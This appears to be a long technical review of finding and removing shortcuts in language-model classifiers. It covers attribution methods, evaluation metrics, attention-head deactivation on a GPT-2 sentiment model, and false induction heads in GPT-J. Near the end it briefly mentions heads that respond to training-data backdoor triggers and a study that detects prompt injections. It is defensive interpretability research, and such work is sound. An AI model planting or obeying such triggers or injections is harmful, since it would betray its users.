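The test compares names only with other names, not with the rest of the review. Suppose the Bad actor scores 2.0 in every review and random names score 0.5, but the word "wonderful" scores 3.0. The scores separate the names perfectly, yet someone reading the list of top words would see "wonderful" first. This matters because a developer who does not suspect the name has no second version of the review to compare.

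Poor separation can occur even when the method is accurate. If only a handful of a model's training reviews included the Bad actor, the name barely changes the prediction, so an accurate method should score it about the same as any other name.

### AUROC and Cohen's d

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen score for the Bad actor is higher than a randomly chosen score for a random name. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not distinguish the names, and 1.0 means every score for the Bad actor is higher than every score for a random name.

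AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In use, a detector also needs a threshold above which it flags a name, and the order does not show how much room there is for one. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's d, the distance between the two means in units of the typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sigma_{\text{pool}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{pool}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2}}$$

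Here $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the shortcut scores, and $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$ are those of the random-name scores. The two detectors below are invented.

| Detector | Random names | Shortcut name | AUROC | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.10, 1.20, 1.30, 1.40 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

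Both detectors have a perfect AUROC, but detector A's threshold has to fall between 0.40 and 0.45 to separate the two groups. A developer who has seen only the two highest scores in each group might put the threshold halfway between the two pairs' averages. That gives 0.525 for detector A, which misses the shortcut that scored 0.45, and 0.85 for detector B, which still separates all eight scores.

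Cohen's d can also mislead, because one extreme score can inflate the standard deviation. If detector B's highest score were 10 instead of 1.40, d would fall from 8.9 to about 1.2, although the range of thresholds that separates the two groups would be the same. It is safest to look at the full distributions as well.

### How LIME and Integrated Gradients score a word

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random subset of words missing, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ that predicts these outputs from which words are present, by minimizing

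$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's output on a copy $z$, $z'$ is the list of words present in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original text $x$. Each word's score is its coefficient in $g$. If the probability of "negative" tends to fall whenever "Sandler" is missing, the name gets a high score.

LIME has found real shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the words behind the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Even with the headers removed, the classifier picked up the names of frequent posters, much as GPT-2 picks up actors in ActorCorr.

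The linear model is also LIME's main limitation. If a word's effect depends strongly on which other words are present, no single coefficient describes it well. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can estimate the size of this problem by checking how well $g$ fits the copies.

Integrated Gradients starts from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how gradients can miss an important input. Its example is the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0.

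Their method avoids this by averaging the gradients along a straight line from an uninformative baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along half of the line and 0 along the other half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.

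Integrated Gradients needs a baseline input, which is hard to choose for text. A black image can serve as the baseline for images, but no word embedding clearly represents the absence of input. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros. When Bastings and colleagues searched for single-token shortcuts in a BERT model trained on IMDB, Integrated Gradients found the shortcut token in 59% of texts with the zero baseline, 99% with the embedding of BERT's mask token, and 28% with that of its padding token. Eshuijs and colleagues do not say which baseline they used, so their results for Integrated Gradients may reflect a poor choice of baseline.

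### How HTA compared

HTA and LIME had about the same AUROC for separating the Bad actor from random names, and both did better than Integrated Gradients across the shortcut frequencies tested. HTA did better than LIME on Cohen's d, so its threshold should be easier to set from a few examples. Summing the token scores usually worked best for HTA, while taking the maximum sometimes worked better for the other two methods, but the choice made little difference. Eshuijs and colleagues plot these results without giving the values.

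HTA's advantage over LIME is plausible but needs confirmation in other settings. Eshuijs and colleagues designed HTA after studying how GPT-2 handles actors' names in ActorCorr, then tested it on the same kind of name in the same dataset. They leave open whether it would work for other shortcuts. The scores also have different scales, because LIME usually explains a probability, which cannot go above 1, while a logit difference has no limit. When the model is already nearly certain, a name can change the logit difference a lot and the probability hardly at all, which may explain part of HTA's lead on Cohen's d.

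HTA's advantage in computation is much clearer, since it needs one forward pass per review. The main text says LIME needs 3,000 passes per review, but the appendix says the team used 1,000 altered copies. Scoring 1,000 reviews with two names each would take 2,000 passes with HTA and either 2 or 6 million with LIME. The discrepancy probably has little effect on the accuracy comparison, since Bastings and colleagues found that going from 1,000 to 3,000 copies barely improved LIME's precision.

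### Reviews without a planted name

Eshuijs and colleagues also applied the three methods to reviews without an inserted shortcut. Nobody knows which words the model relied on in these reviews, so they counted how many of the five highest-scoring words in each sentence were strongly positive or negative according to a standard sentiment word list. They also measured how concentrated the scores were using entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the total score and high when many tokens share it evenly.

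| Method | Sentiment words found | Entropy | Mean position of the top token within a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTA | 29 | 3.467 | 1.692 |
| LIME | 29 | 4.509 | 1.600 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16 | 5.260 | 1.514 |

If the entropies use base-2 logarithms, which would fit the length of two-sentence reviews, they correspond to scores spread evenly over about 11 tokens for HTA, 23 for LIME and 38 for Integrated Gradients. HTA's output is therefore easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate, since a method that always put its whole score on the word "the" would have an entropy of zero.

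One review ends with "Rating: 4/10". HTA gave its highest score in the review, 0.869, to "10", and a lower score to "4". Because of the causal mask, only the vector at "10" can contain the whole rating. The score for "10" therefore reflects the whole phrase, just as the score for a full stop can reflect the sentence before it. The last column of the table shows the same pattern within words that have several tokens, where HTA's highest score tends to fall on a later token. LIME's top token in this review was "vampire" and Integrated Gradients' was "annoy", and neither method gave the rating much importance.

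The other examples are harder to judge. In a review that begins "The blame of this terrible flick lies with the director", HTA's top token was "director" and LIME's was "terrible". In another, HTA's top token was the end of a name, while LIME and Integrated Gradients both chose "idiot". Eshuijs and colleagues take the name to be Tarantino's and suggest it may be a natural shortcut. A human reader would probably prefer "terrible" and "idiot", but a model that relies on shortcuts would tend to use "director" or "Tarantino" instead. Counting sentiment words has the same problem, because it scores a method by whether it picks the words people think should matter.

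### The protocol that Bastings and colleagues used

In 2021, before ActorCorr, Bastings and colleagues set out a protocol for grading attribution methods with planted shortcuts. The evaluator chooses a type of shortcut, trains one model on data that contains it and another on the original data, and confirms that only the first model can use the shortcut. Each attribution method then ranks the tokens in every test text, and it gets a better grade the closer the shortcut tokens are to the top.

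The main measure, precision at k, is the share of the k shortcut tokens that appear among the k highest-scoring tokens. The mean rank measures how far down the ranking one has to go to find all of them. Unlike the test on ActorCorr, both measures compare the shortcut with the other words in the same text, the same comparison a developer looking for an unknown shortcut would see.

The planted shortcuts were of three types. In the simplest, a single token such as "#0" determined the label. In the second, the token determined the label only if another special token appeared in the same text. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens, so "#0" before "#1" meant one label and the reverse meant the other. The table gives the precision on IMDB reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

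| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

On the LSTM, all four methods find the single-token shortcut every time, so a test with only that shortcut would have shown no difference between them. The methods' ranking changes when the shortcut has two tokens, and it also differs between the models. The length of the gradient is by far the best choice for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM.

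Small changes in settings mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for a token is a vector, and the table uses its length. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the vector's entries instead, which lets positive and negative entries cancel, the precision for single tokens on BERT fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. LIME did better on BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than when it deleted them.

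These rankings are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from models quite unlike GPT-2 and its successors. The length of the gradient also did well for BERT on the subject-verb benchmark, but poorly for GPT-2. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) supports the more general finding, arguing that a method's tendency to favour certain words or positions can depend on the method, the type of model and even the random seed used in training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still recommends the protocol because it provides a known answer about what the model relies on, which human annotations alone can't supply. Nobody appears to have evaluated HTA this way, and precision at k for the actors' names would be a useful addition to the ActorCorr results.

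### Does attention explain a prediction?

HTA multiplies each token's label content by an attention weight, so it is subject to an older dispute about whether attention weights show which words caused a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation* by comparing how attention ranked the words in IMDB reviews with rankings by gradient and by the effect of removing each word. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with removal.

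Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste", which seems like a good explanation for its prediction. But they found that a very different set of weights, with "was" among the most attended words, gave the same prediction. The two words can't both be the main reason for the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and compared the result with removing a random weight. In 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither change altered the model's decision. They also removed words from the attention layer's input. Removing them in order of attention weight changed the decision sooner than removing them at random, but removing them in order of gradient often required far fewer removals. They conclude that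 attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that the trained model would never have produced the substituted weights, because the component that produces its weights learned together with the rest of the network. They add that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. To test whether attention weights carry information, they used them in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.863 with equal weights. It reached only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter, but this does not show that a particular word caused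 a particular prediction.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention for faithful token scores when other methods exist for that purpose. A reasonable answer for HTA is that it combines attention weights with the label content of the vectors the head reads. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed how much those vectors can matter. BERT gives very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the vectors it reads there tend to be short when the weights are large (rank correlation −0.69), so the token contributes little to the head's output. HTA's label content depends on which label the vector favours as well as on the vector's length.

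This reply answers the objection that a large weight may carry nothing, but part of Jain and Wallace's objection remains. Suppose a head reads two positions that both have a label content of −2. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its output has a logit difference of −2, and reversing the weights gives the same output. HTA scores the positions at −1.8 and −0.2 in the first case and swaps the scores in the second. Both results correctly describe where the head read its information. But if the high-scoring token were removed, the head might read the other position and still favour the same label.

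### Replacing the token

Only changing the input can settle whether the prediction depends on the token. Kadem and Zheng describe two requirements for a faithful explanation: removing what the explanation marks as important should change the result substantially, and removing what it marks as unimportant should change the result little.

LIME works by removing words, so its agreement with HTA on the actors' names is some evidence that HTA's scores reflect causal effects. But Sundararajan and colleagues warn that deleting words can change the output just by making the input unnatural. Replacing the name with another of the same gender and token length avoids this problem, and using several replacements reduces the risk that one name's own associations skew the result.

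Eshuijs and colleagues made this replacement, and accuracy dropped, which shows that the names matter across the test set. They did not report whether HTA's score for the name predicts the effect in each review. This would be simple to check, because the grading procedure already runs every review with both names. For each review, one would subtract the logit difference with the random name from the logit difference with the Bad actor's name, then see whether the name's HTA score is highest in the reviews with the largest changes.

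Testing a suspected natural shortcut requires replacing the whole phrase that the score may represent. Replacing only "10" in "4/10" could produce "4/7", an odd rating that would be little help in learning how the model uses ratings. Changing the whole rating to "8/10" is a better test, similar to the edits Pezeshkpour and colleagues used to flip a BERT model's predictions. For "Tarantino", one would substitute other directors and compare the effect with that of replacing a low-scoring name in the same review. If neither replacement changes the logit difference much, the high score is not evidence of a shortcut in that review, unless another mention of the director remains. Replacing all the mentions together would rule out that possibility.

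## Deactivating the heads and measuring accuracy and shortcut reliance

Once a replacement test has confirmed that the model relies on an actor's name, the heads that attend to the name are an obvious place to intervene. Deactivating a head means overwriting what it adds to the residual stream while the model runs, with no retraining. When Eshuijs and colleagues did this on ActorCorr, the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name shrank from 30 percentage points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews barely changed. How to interpret this result depends on which heads they deactivated, what they replaced the heads' outputs with, and what they compared the outcome with.

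### Which heads, and how many

Path patching or HTA's threshold gives a list of candidate heads. Not every candidate is worth removing, because a head that carries the shortcut may also carry real evidence. In the invented example used to explain HTA, Head 1 took −2.40 from "Freeman" and +0.45 from "dozed" and "off" together, while Head 2 took −0.60 and +1.30 from the same words. Removing Head 1 therefore takes away about five times as much shortcut as evidence, while removing Head 2 takes away about twice as much evidence as shortcut. Averaging such scores over a few hundred reviews would rank the candidates with little computation, but the effect of removing a head can only be measured by removing it.

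The effect of removing heads depends as much on how many are removed as on how they are ranked. Saha Roy removed sets of different sizes from the 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B at the point where the model writes the first letter of a diagnosis code. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for its chosen letter each removal eliminated. A value above 100% means the model now prefers another letter, and a negative value means its preference for the original letter grew.

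| Heads removed | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 0% | −15% |
| 8 | 62% | 0% | −36% |
| 40 | 124% | 4% | 89% |
| 100 | 160% | 9% | 157% |

Deactivating the bottom 100 heads in the ranking does as much damage as deactivating the top 100. The ranking subtracts each head's effect in ordinary prose, so heads that matter everywhere can end up near the bottom, and a large enough bottom set includes some of them. Removal alone therefore can't distinguish heads that carry a decision from heads that the model needs for almost anything. In a second test, copying the outputs of the top 100 heads into another patient's summary restored 96% of the original choice, while copying those of the bottom 100 pushed the model further from it.

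One hundred of 1,600 heads is about 6%, which would be nine heads in GPT-2 small. The threshold for general damage may differ there, but the result is a reason to add heads to the deactivated set one at a time and to stop when ACAC no longer falls or when accuracy on the original reviews starts to fall. The experimenter should choose the stopping point on validation reviews, because choosing it on the test reviews will make the repair look better than it is.

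An intervention also has to specify token positions. In Saha Roy's study, one group of heads makes it possible to force a correct early answer from the model, and another acts when the model writes the letter. Removing the top 16 heads of the first group over the 64 tokens before the forced answer became reliable reduced the preference in that answer by 132%, compared with 16% for the second group. When Saha Roy removed the heads only over the words that force the answer, the second group had the larger effect, at 101% compared with 48% for the first.

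The choice of positions matters less for the GPT-2 classifier, which gives its label at the last position. A head in the final layer, layer 11, can affect the label only through its output at that position, because no later head can move information there from other positions. A head in layer 10 can also affect the label through its output at other positions, which attention in layer 11 can move to the last one.

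### What to put in place of the output

Six interventions are in common use or follow directly from the formula for a head's output. The table applies them to Head 1, whose attention was 0.6 on "Freeman", 0.1 on "dozed" and 0.3 on "off", with label contents of −4.0, +3.0 and +0.5 respectively. Numbers above zero favour the label "negative". The mean of −0.40 is also invented.

| Intervention | From the name | From the other words | Head's logit difference |
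|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.40 | +0.45 | −1.95 |
| Set the output to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it with the mean over many reviews | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Replace it with the output for a neutral name | 0 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Make attention uniform | −1.33 | +1.17 | −0.17 |
| Halve the output | −1.20 | +0.225 | −0.975 |
| Block attention to the name | 0 | +1.125 | +1.125 |

Setting the head's output to zero removes the shortcut and the evidence, along with anything the head adds on every input. If the head shifts the prediction 0.40 towards "positive" on an average review, zeroing it moves every prediction 0.40 towards "negative", including those for reviews that mention no actor. Replacing the output with its mean keeps this average contribution and removes only what varies between reviews.

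The result then depends on which outputs go into the mean. Saha Roy averages a head's output over the same patient's summary, which preserves whatever the head outputs throughout that document. In a film review, such an average could still include some of the actor's influence, because later positions can attend to the name. An average over many reviews avoids this problem if the two shortcut actors are absent or appear equally often.

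Zero and mean replacement can both be built into the model permanently. Setting the head's block of the output matrix to zero has the same effect as zeroing the head's output. For mean replacement, the mean vector is also added to the layer's output bias. Both are therefore practical for deployment, while the other replacements would need extra computation on every review.

Resampling replaces the head's output with its output from another run. If that run uses a randomly chosen review, the new output carries evidence about the wrong film, so the experimenter has to repeat the test with several reviews and average the results. If it uses the same review with a neutral name, as in path patching, only the effect of the name disappears. In the table and the earlier example, the neutral name also shifts some of the head's attention to "dozed" and "off". Using a neutral name gives the most precise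 replacement, but it requires knowing which name to replace.

Uniform attention gives every position the same weight and doesn't change the head's value-output matrix. The head no longer selects tokens, but it still passes on their content. With three tokens, the name gets a third of the weight, but in a prompt of 100 tokens it would get only 1%, and its contribution would shrink to −0.04. However, a head that usually attends to the first token of the prompt would instead write an average over the whole prompt, so it may add label information that it normally doesn't pass on.

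Scaling multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. It weakens the shortcut from the name and the evidence in the same proportion, so the head in the example still pushes towards "positive", but half as strongly. Scaling is useful when removing a head entirely would lose too much evidence.

Blocking hides particular tokens from a head before the softmax, so the head's attention is divided among the remaining tokens. Saha Roy used it to check what individual heads read. One head in layer 30 put 33% of its attention on earlier mentions of a similar diagnosis code. Blocking those mentions removed the head's entire effect on the choice between the two codes, while blocking comparable tokens elsewhere removed none of it. Another head, in layer 28, read the list of codes under the chosen letter, and blocking that list removed 70% of its effect.

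On ActorCorr, blocking would keep the Label Heads available for the rest of the review. But it requires finding the name in every new text, for example with the tagger that Eshuijs and colleagues used to build the dataset. Anyone who can do that could also replace the name in the input, which would remove its influence through every component. Blocking also doesn't stop the heads from using information about the actor that earlier layers have copied to a pronoun or a full stop. Blocking is therefore more useful for finding out what a head does than for repairing a model.

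### When the model leaves its normal range

During training, later components adapted to the vectors that earlier ones normally produce, so an unusual replacement for a head's output can disrupt them and lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to what the head contributed. Zeroing carries this risk when a head's usual output has a large constant part. Replacing the output with its mean can carry it too, because a head that pushes strongly towards either "positive" or "negative" may never produce anything in between. An output from another review is normal, but it may not fit the other heads' outputs for the current review. The safest replacement is the head's output for the same review with a neutral name.

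Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) provide an extreme example in *Thinking Sparks!*, where they zeroed groups of roughly 5 to 10 heads in reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When they zeroed heads found on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored zero on all four benchmarks, including one on which it had scored 66.2. Three of the benchmarks are in mathematics. The fourth, GPQA, is multiple choice, so a score of zero suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers. On the benchmark where the smaller model had scored 66.2, zeroing TriviaQA heads lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 81.9 to 79.5.

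The collapse has at least two possible explanations. The heads may have done something essential, or the zeros may have disrupted later layers. Replacing the heads' outputs with their means instead of zeros would help distinguish between these. If the model recovers, it didn't depend on the information in those outputs that varied from text to text.

It is tempting to treat scaling as a gentler form of zeroing, but its effects need not lie between those of zeroing and doing nothing. Park and colleagues applied both to the same heads in Qwen3-8B, with the model's thinking mode turned off:

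| Heads | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
| Halved | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |
| Zeroed | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |

Halving the heads did more harm than zeroing them on AMC, and on AIME'24 the two changes had opposite effects. Some of this may be chance, since AIME, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems a year, and the gap between 20.0 and 36.6 is five problems. Still, these results are a reason to test several scaling factors instead of assuming that a smaller change is safer.

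The risk is probably lower for the Label Heads in GPT-2 than for heads in the middle of a large model. Only that layer's MLP and the final LayerNorm come after a head in the last layer, so an unusual vector can disrupt few components. The model also doesn't have to write a long solution, where one early mistake can make the rest wrong.

### The ActorCorr result

Eshuijs and colleagues measured accuracy on all six combinations of review and name, before and after deactivating the heads. Accuracy is given in per cent, and changes are in percentage points.

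| Reviews | Name | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5 | 82.2 | −0.3 |
| Positive | Bad actor (anti-correlated) | 62.9 | 81.4 | +18.5 |
| Positive | Good actor (correlated) | 97.7 | 89.4 | −8.3 |
| Negative | Original | 72.5 | 73.1 | +0.6 |
| Negative | Good actor (anti-correlated) | 31.6 | 61.8 | +30.2 |
| Negative | Bad actor (correlated) | 88.7 | 74.8 | −13.9 |

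Before deactivation, ACAC was

$$\frac{(82.5 - 62.9) + (72.5 - 31.6)}{2} = \frac{19.6 + 40.9}{2} = 30.25$$

and afterwards

$$\frac{(82.2 - 81.4) + (73.1 - 61.8)}{2} = \frac{0.8 + 11.3}{2} = 6.05$$

Deactivation therefore removed 80% of the damage from misleading names. Comparing the two values is fair here because ordinary accuracy hardly moved.

The changes on original names are too small to interpret. With about 5,000 reviews in each class, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of roughly half a percentage point. A small net change can also result from many individual changes that mostly cancel out. A fall of 0.3 points could mean that 15 predictions became wrong, or that 515 became wrong and 500 became correct. Counting the changes in each direction would distinguish these cases and show whether the heads helped the model classify reviews without a shortcut actor.

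Nearly all of the accuracy lost on correlated names had come from the shortcut. Before deactivation, the Good actor's name raised accuracy on positive reviews by 97.7 − 82.5 = 15.2 points. Afterwards, it raised accuracy by 89.4 − 82.2 = 7.2 points. This smaller gain accounts for 8.0 of the 8.3 points lost, and the other 0.3 is the fall in accuracy on original names. On negative reviews, the gain from the Bad actor's name shrank from 16.2 points to 1.7. This decrease of 14.5 points is larger than the observed drop of 13.9 because accuracy on original names rose by 0.6.

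A test set with the same make-up as the training data would show almost no sign that deactivation had weakened the shortcut. Accuracy on reviews with a helpful name fell by 11.1 points, averaged over the two classes. If 0.3% of the reviews contained a shortcut name, always a helpful one, that drop would lower overall accuracy by about 0.03 points.

### The influence that remains

The two actors did not lose influence equally. Because the test set has as many positive as negative reviews, the table above also gives the share of reviews that the model labels positive with each name:

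| Name in the review | Labelled positive before | Labelled positive after |
|---|---|---|
| Good actor | 83.1% | 63.8% |
| Original | 55.0% | 54.6% |
| Bad actor | 37.1% | 53.3% |

After the heads are deactivated, the model labels reviews with the Bad actor's name almost as it does with the original names, and the difference has shrunk from 17.9 points to 1.3. The Good actor's name still adds about 9 points to the share labelled positive, down from 28. It lowers accuracy by 11.3 points on negative reviews and raises it by 7.2 on positive ones. The ACAC of 6 combines the Bad actor shortcut, which has nearly disappeared, with the Good actor shortcut, which is still substantial.

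With the original names (middle row), the share of reviews labelled positive fell by less than half a point. Deactivating the heads, whether by zeroing or another replacement, therefore did not push all reviews towards one label.

The Good actor's remaining influence has several possible explanations. If the search for heads used only the Bad actor's name, it may have missed heads that matter for the Good actor, as the runs for Sandler and Freeman suggest. The remaining effect may also run through MLPs or through heads too weak to make the list. GPT-2 may also have linked the Good actor with praise before it was trained on ActorCorr, in which case part of the effect did not come from the planted shortcut.

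Path patching on negative reviews with the Good actor's name would show whether other heads carry the name's influence. If they do, deactivating them as well should reduce the 11.3 points. To test for an older association, one could train the same classifier on reviews that never mention either actor and measure how much the Good actor's name shifts its labels.

### What the experiment leaves open

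The figures before deactivation match those of a single model in the appendix, trained with Tom Hanks as the Good actor and Nicolas Cage as the Bad one at a frequency of 0.3%. Its ACAC of 30 was close to the average of 33 for the four main models, so it isn't unusual. But the leading heads differ between trained models, so removing them might not work equally well in each. The result shows that deactivation can work on a GPT-2 classifier, but one model isn't enough to tell how often it does.

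The paper also doesn't state how many heads Eshuijs and colleagues deactivated or what they replaced the heads' output with. Path patching found 10.0, 10.6 and 11.2 as the leading heads for Cage at this frequency, but these may not be the ones they removed. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to get both details from the team or its code. The missing replacement value matters less because accuracy on original names shows no general damage, but it would still help to know whether a different replacement would have reduced the Good actor's influence further.

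A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with random heads. A network can sometimes lose many heads without much effect. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences, some of which they then corrupted. Removing four, six or all eight heads in one layer left accuracy close to its normal level. That result is an average over the layers, so there may still be one layer whose heads the model needs, and the model is far simpler than GPT-2. Even so, the small loss of accuracy on original reviews isn't enough to conclude that the deactivated heads did little except carry the shortcut.

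The fall in ACAC is better evidence, since there is no obvious reason why removing arbitrary heads should make the model less sensitive to actors' names. It isn't conclusive, because late heads as a group might carry much of the name's influence, in which case removing almost any of them would lower ACAC. A fair control would remove the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Layers 10 and 11 of GPT-2 small have 24 heads, which form 2,024 sets of three. Testing 100 of those sets on all 30,000 test inputs would take 3 million forward passes, which is feasible for a model of this size.

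### A minimal reporting standard

A result of this kind should come with the number of heads, the rule that selected them, the positions where they were inactive and the replacement value. Readers also need four sets of measurements to judge it:

- Accuracy with original, correlated and anti-correlated names, for each class separately. The original names show the cost of the repair, and the other two show how much influence each shortcut keeps. ACAC alone would have hidden the difference between Hanks and Cage.
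- The same measurements after removing equally many random heads from the same layers, with the same replacement and for enough draws to show the spread. If the selected heads do no better than most of the random sets, the search for them contributed nothing.
- Performance on an unrelated task, if the model has other uses. Removing head 10.0, for instance, might impair the Mary and John task, where it copies names. One extra benchmark may not be enough. When Park and colleagues zeroed the heads they had linked to reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter model, AIME'24 rose from 40.0 to 53.3 while AMC fell from 81.9 to 78.3.
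- Results from several training runs, with different random seeds and different actors. The experimenter should repeat the search for heads in each run and report the worst run as well as the average.

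## Deactivating heads against other kinds of shortcut

Removing a few heads made one GPT-2 classifier far less sensitive to actors' names, but that is one kind of shortcut in one small model. Other researchers have intervened on heads to stop language models from copying wrong labels in a prompt, favouring whichever example comes last, or responding to a trigger that an attacker planted in the training data. Researchers have also tried similar interventions to stop image models from identifying a bird by the water behind it. These experiments measure success in different ways, and only some include a comparison with random heads, so the sizes of their gains can't be compared directly.

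### Wrong labels in the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt. If the labels are wrong, it tends to repeat the mistake. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) measured this in *Overthinking the Truth* on 14 text classification datasets, using labels that were wrong in a consistent way. In a toy version of the task, the prompt might label tomatoes and garlic as "sport" and then ask about beets. With 40 wrongly labelled examples, GPT-J, a model from 2021, was on average 28 percentage points less accurate than with 40 correctly labelled ones.

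Here the model takes its shortcut from the prompt instead of the training data, by reusing the labels of similar examples, though a prompt with consistently swapped labels arguably asks for swapped answers. To see whether the model also judges the input itself, Halawi and colleagues decoded a prediction after each layer by applying the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to the intermediate residual stream. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correctly and wrongly labeled examples until about layer 13, then diverged. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 with wrongly labeled examples gave better answers than running the whole model. On SST-2, stopping early beat chance when the labels were "Positive" and "Negative", but not when they were "A" and "B". The model therefore seems to use the meaning of the label words before the copied labels dominate its prediction.

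The copying happens mainly in attention. Zeroing all of GPT-J's heads after layer 16 raised its accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.6%, while zeroing the MLPs in those layers raised it only to 38.0%. To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues scored how much each head attends to the labels of examples from the same class as the new input:

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} a^h(y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} a^h(y_i)$$

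Here $a^h(y_i)$ is head $h$'s attention to the label of example $i$, $c_i$ is the true class of that example, $c$ is the true class of the new input, and $n$ is the number of labels. With three labels, a head that puts 0.5 of its attention on the labels of other vegetables and 0.2 on the remaining labels scores 0.5 − 0.2/2 = 0.4.

The score uses only attention, so a high-scoring head might attend to a label without raising its logit. Halawi and colleagues checked this separately on the toy task. On average, the five highest-scoring heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. Across 100 random sets of five heads, this difference averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. They call the selected heads false induction heads, after induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what came next the first time.

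Zeroing these five heads, about 1% of GPT-J's total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets. On a gap of 28 points, that is about 11 points. Accuracy with correct examples fell by 1.26 points, so most of the reduction must have come from higher accuracy with wrong examples. Removing every head after layer 16 reduced the average gap by 40%, from 28.1 points to 16.9. The five heads seem to account for most of what late attention contributes to the copying, although the two percentages are averaged over the datasets differently. The result is more convincing because the search for heads used only the toy task, which is not one of the 14 datasets.

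Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy when the examples had wrong labels. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the selected heads narrowed the gap by 15.1%, while removing random heads widened it by 16.5%. But nearly all of that 16.5% comes from one dataset, on which removing random heads widened the gap by more than 200%. Percentage changes can be very large when the original gap is small, so a comparison in percentage points would be safer. Removing the selected heads also failed to help in some cases. On SICK, a set of sentence pairs, it widened the gap by 19.7% when half the labels were wrong.

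More than half the gap remained even when all the labels were wrong. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components or disrupted later layers by zeroing, and they propose replacing the outputs with their averages instead. They removed the five heads only in GPT-J, so the result may not carry over to every model. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, zeroing all the late heads slightly lowered accuracy with wrong examples, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

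Halawi and colleagues cite a 2023 follow-up that observed the same late loss of accuracy in BLOOM-560M and used intermediate predictions to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input. The decision heads that Sun and colleagues found in newer models in 2026 resemble false induction heads, but a persuasive passage, rather than a similar example, directs their attention.

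### A preference for one label or for the last example

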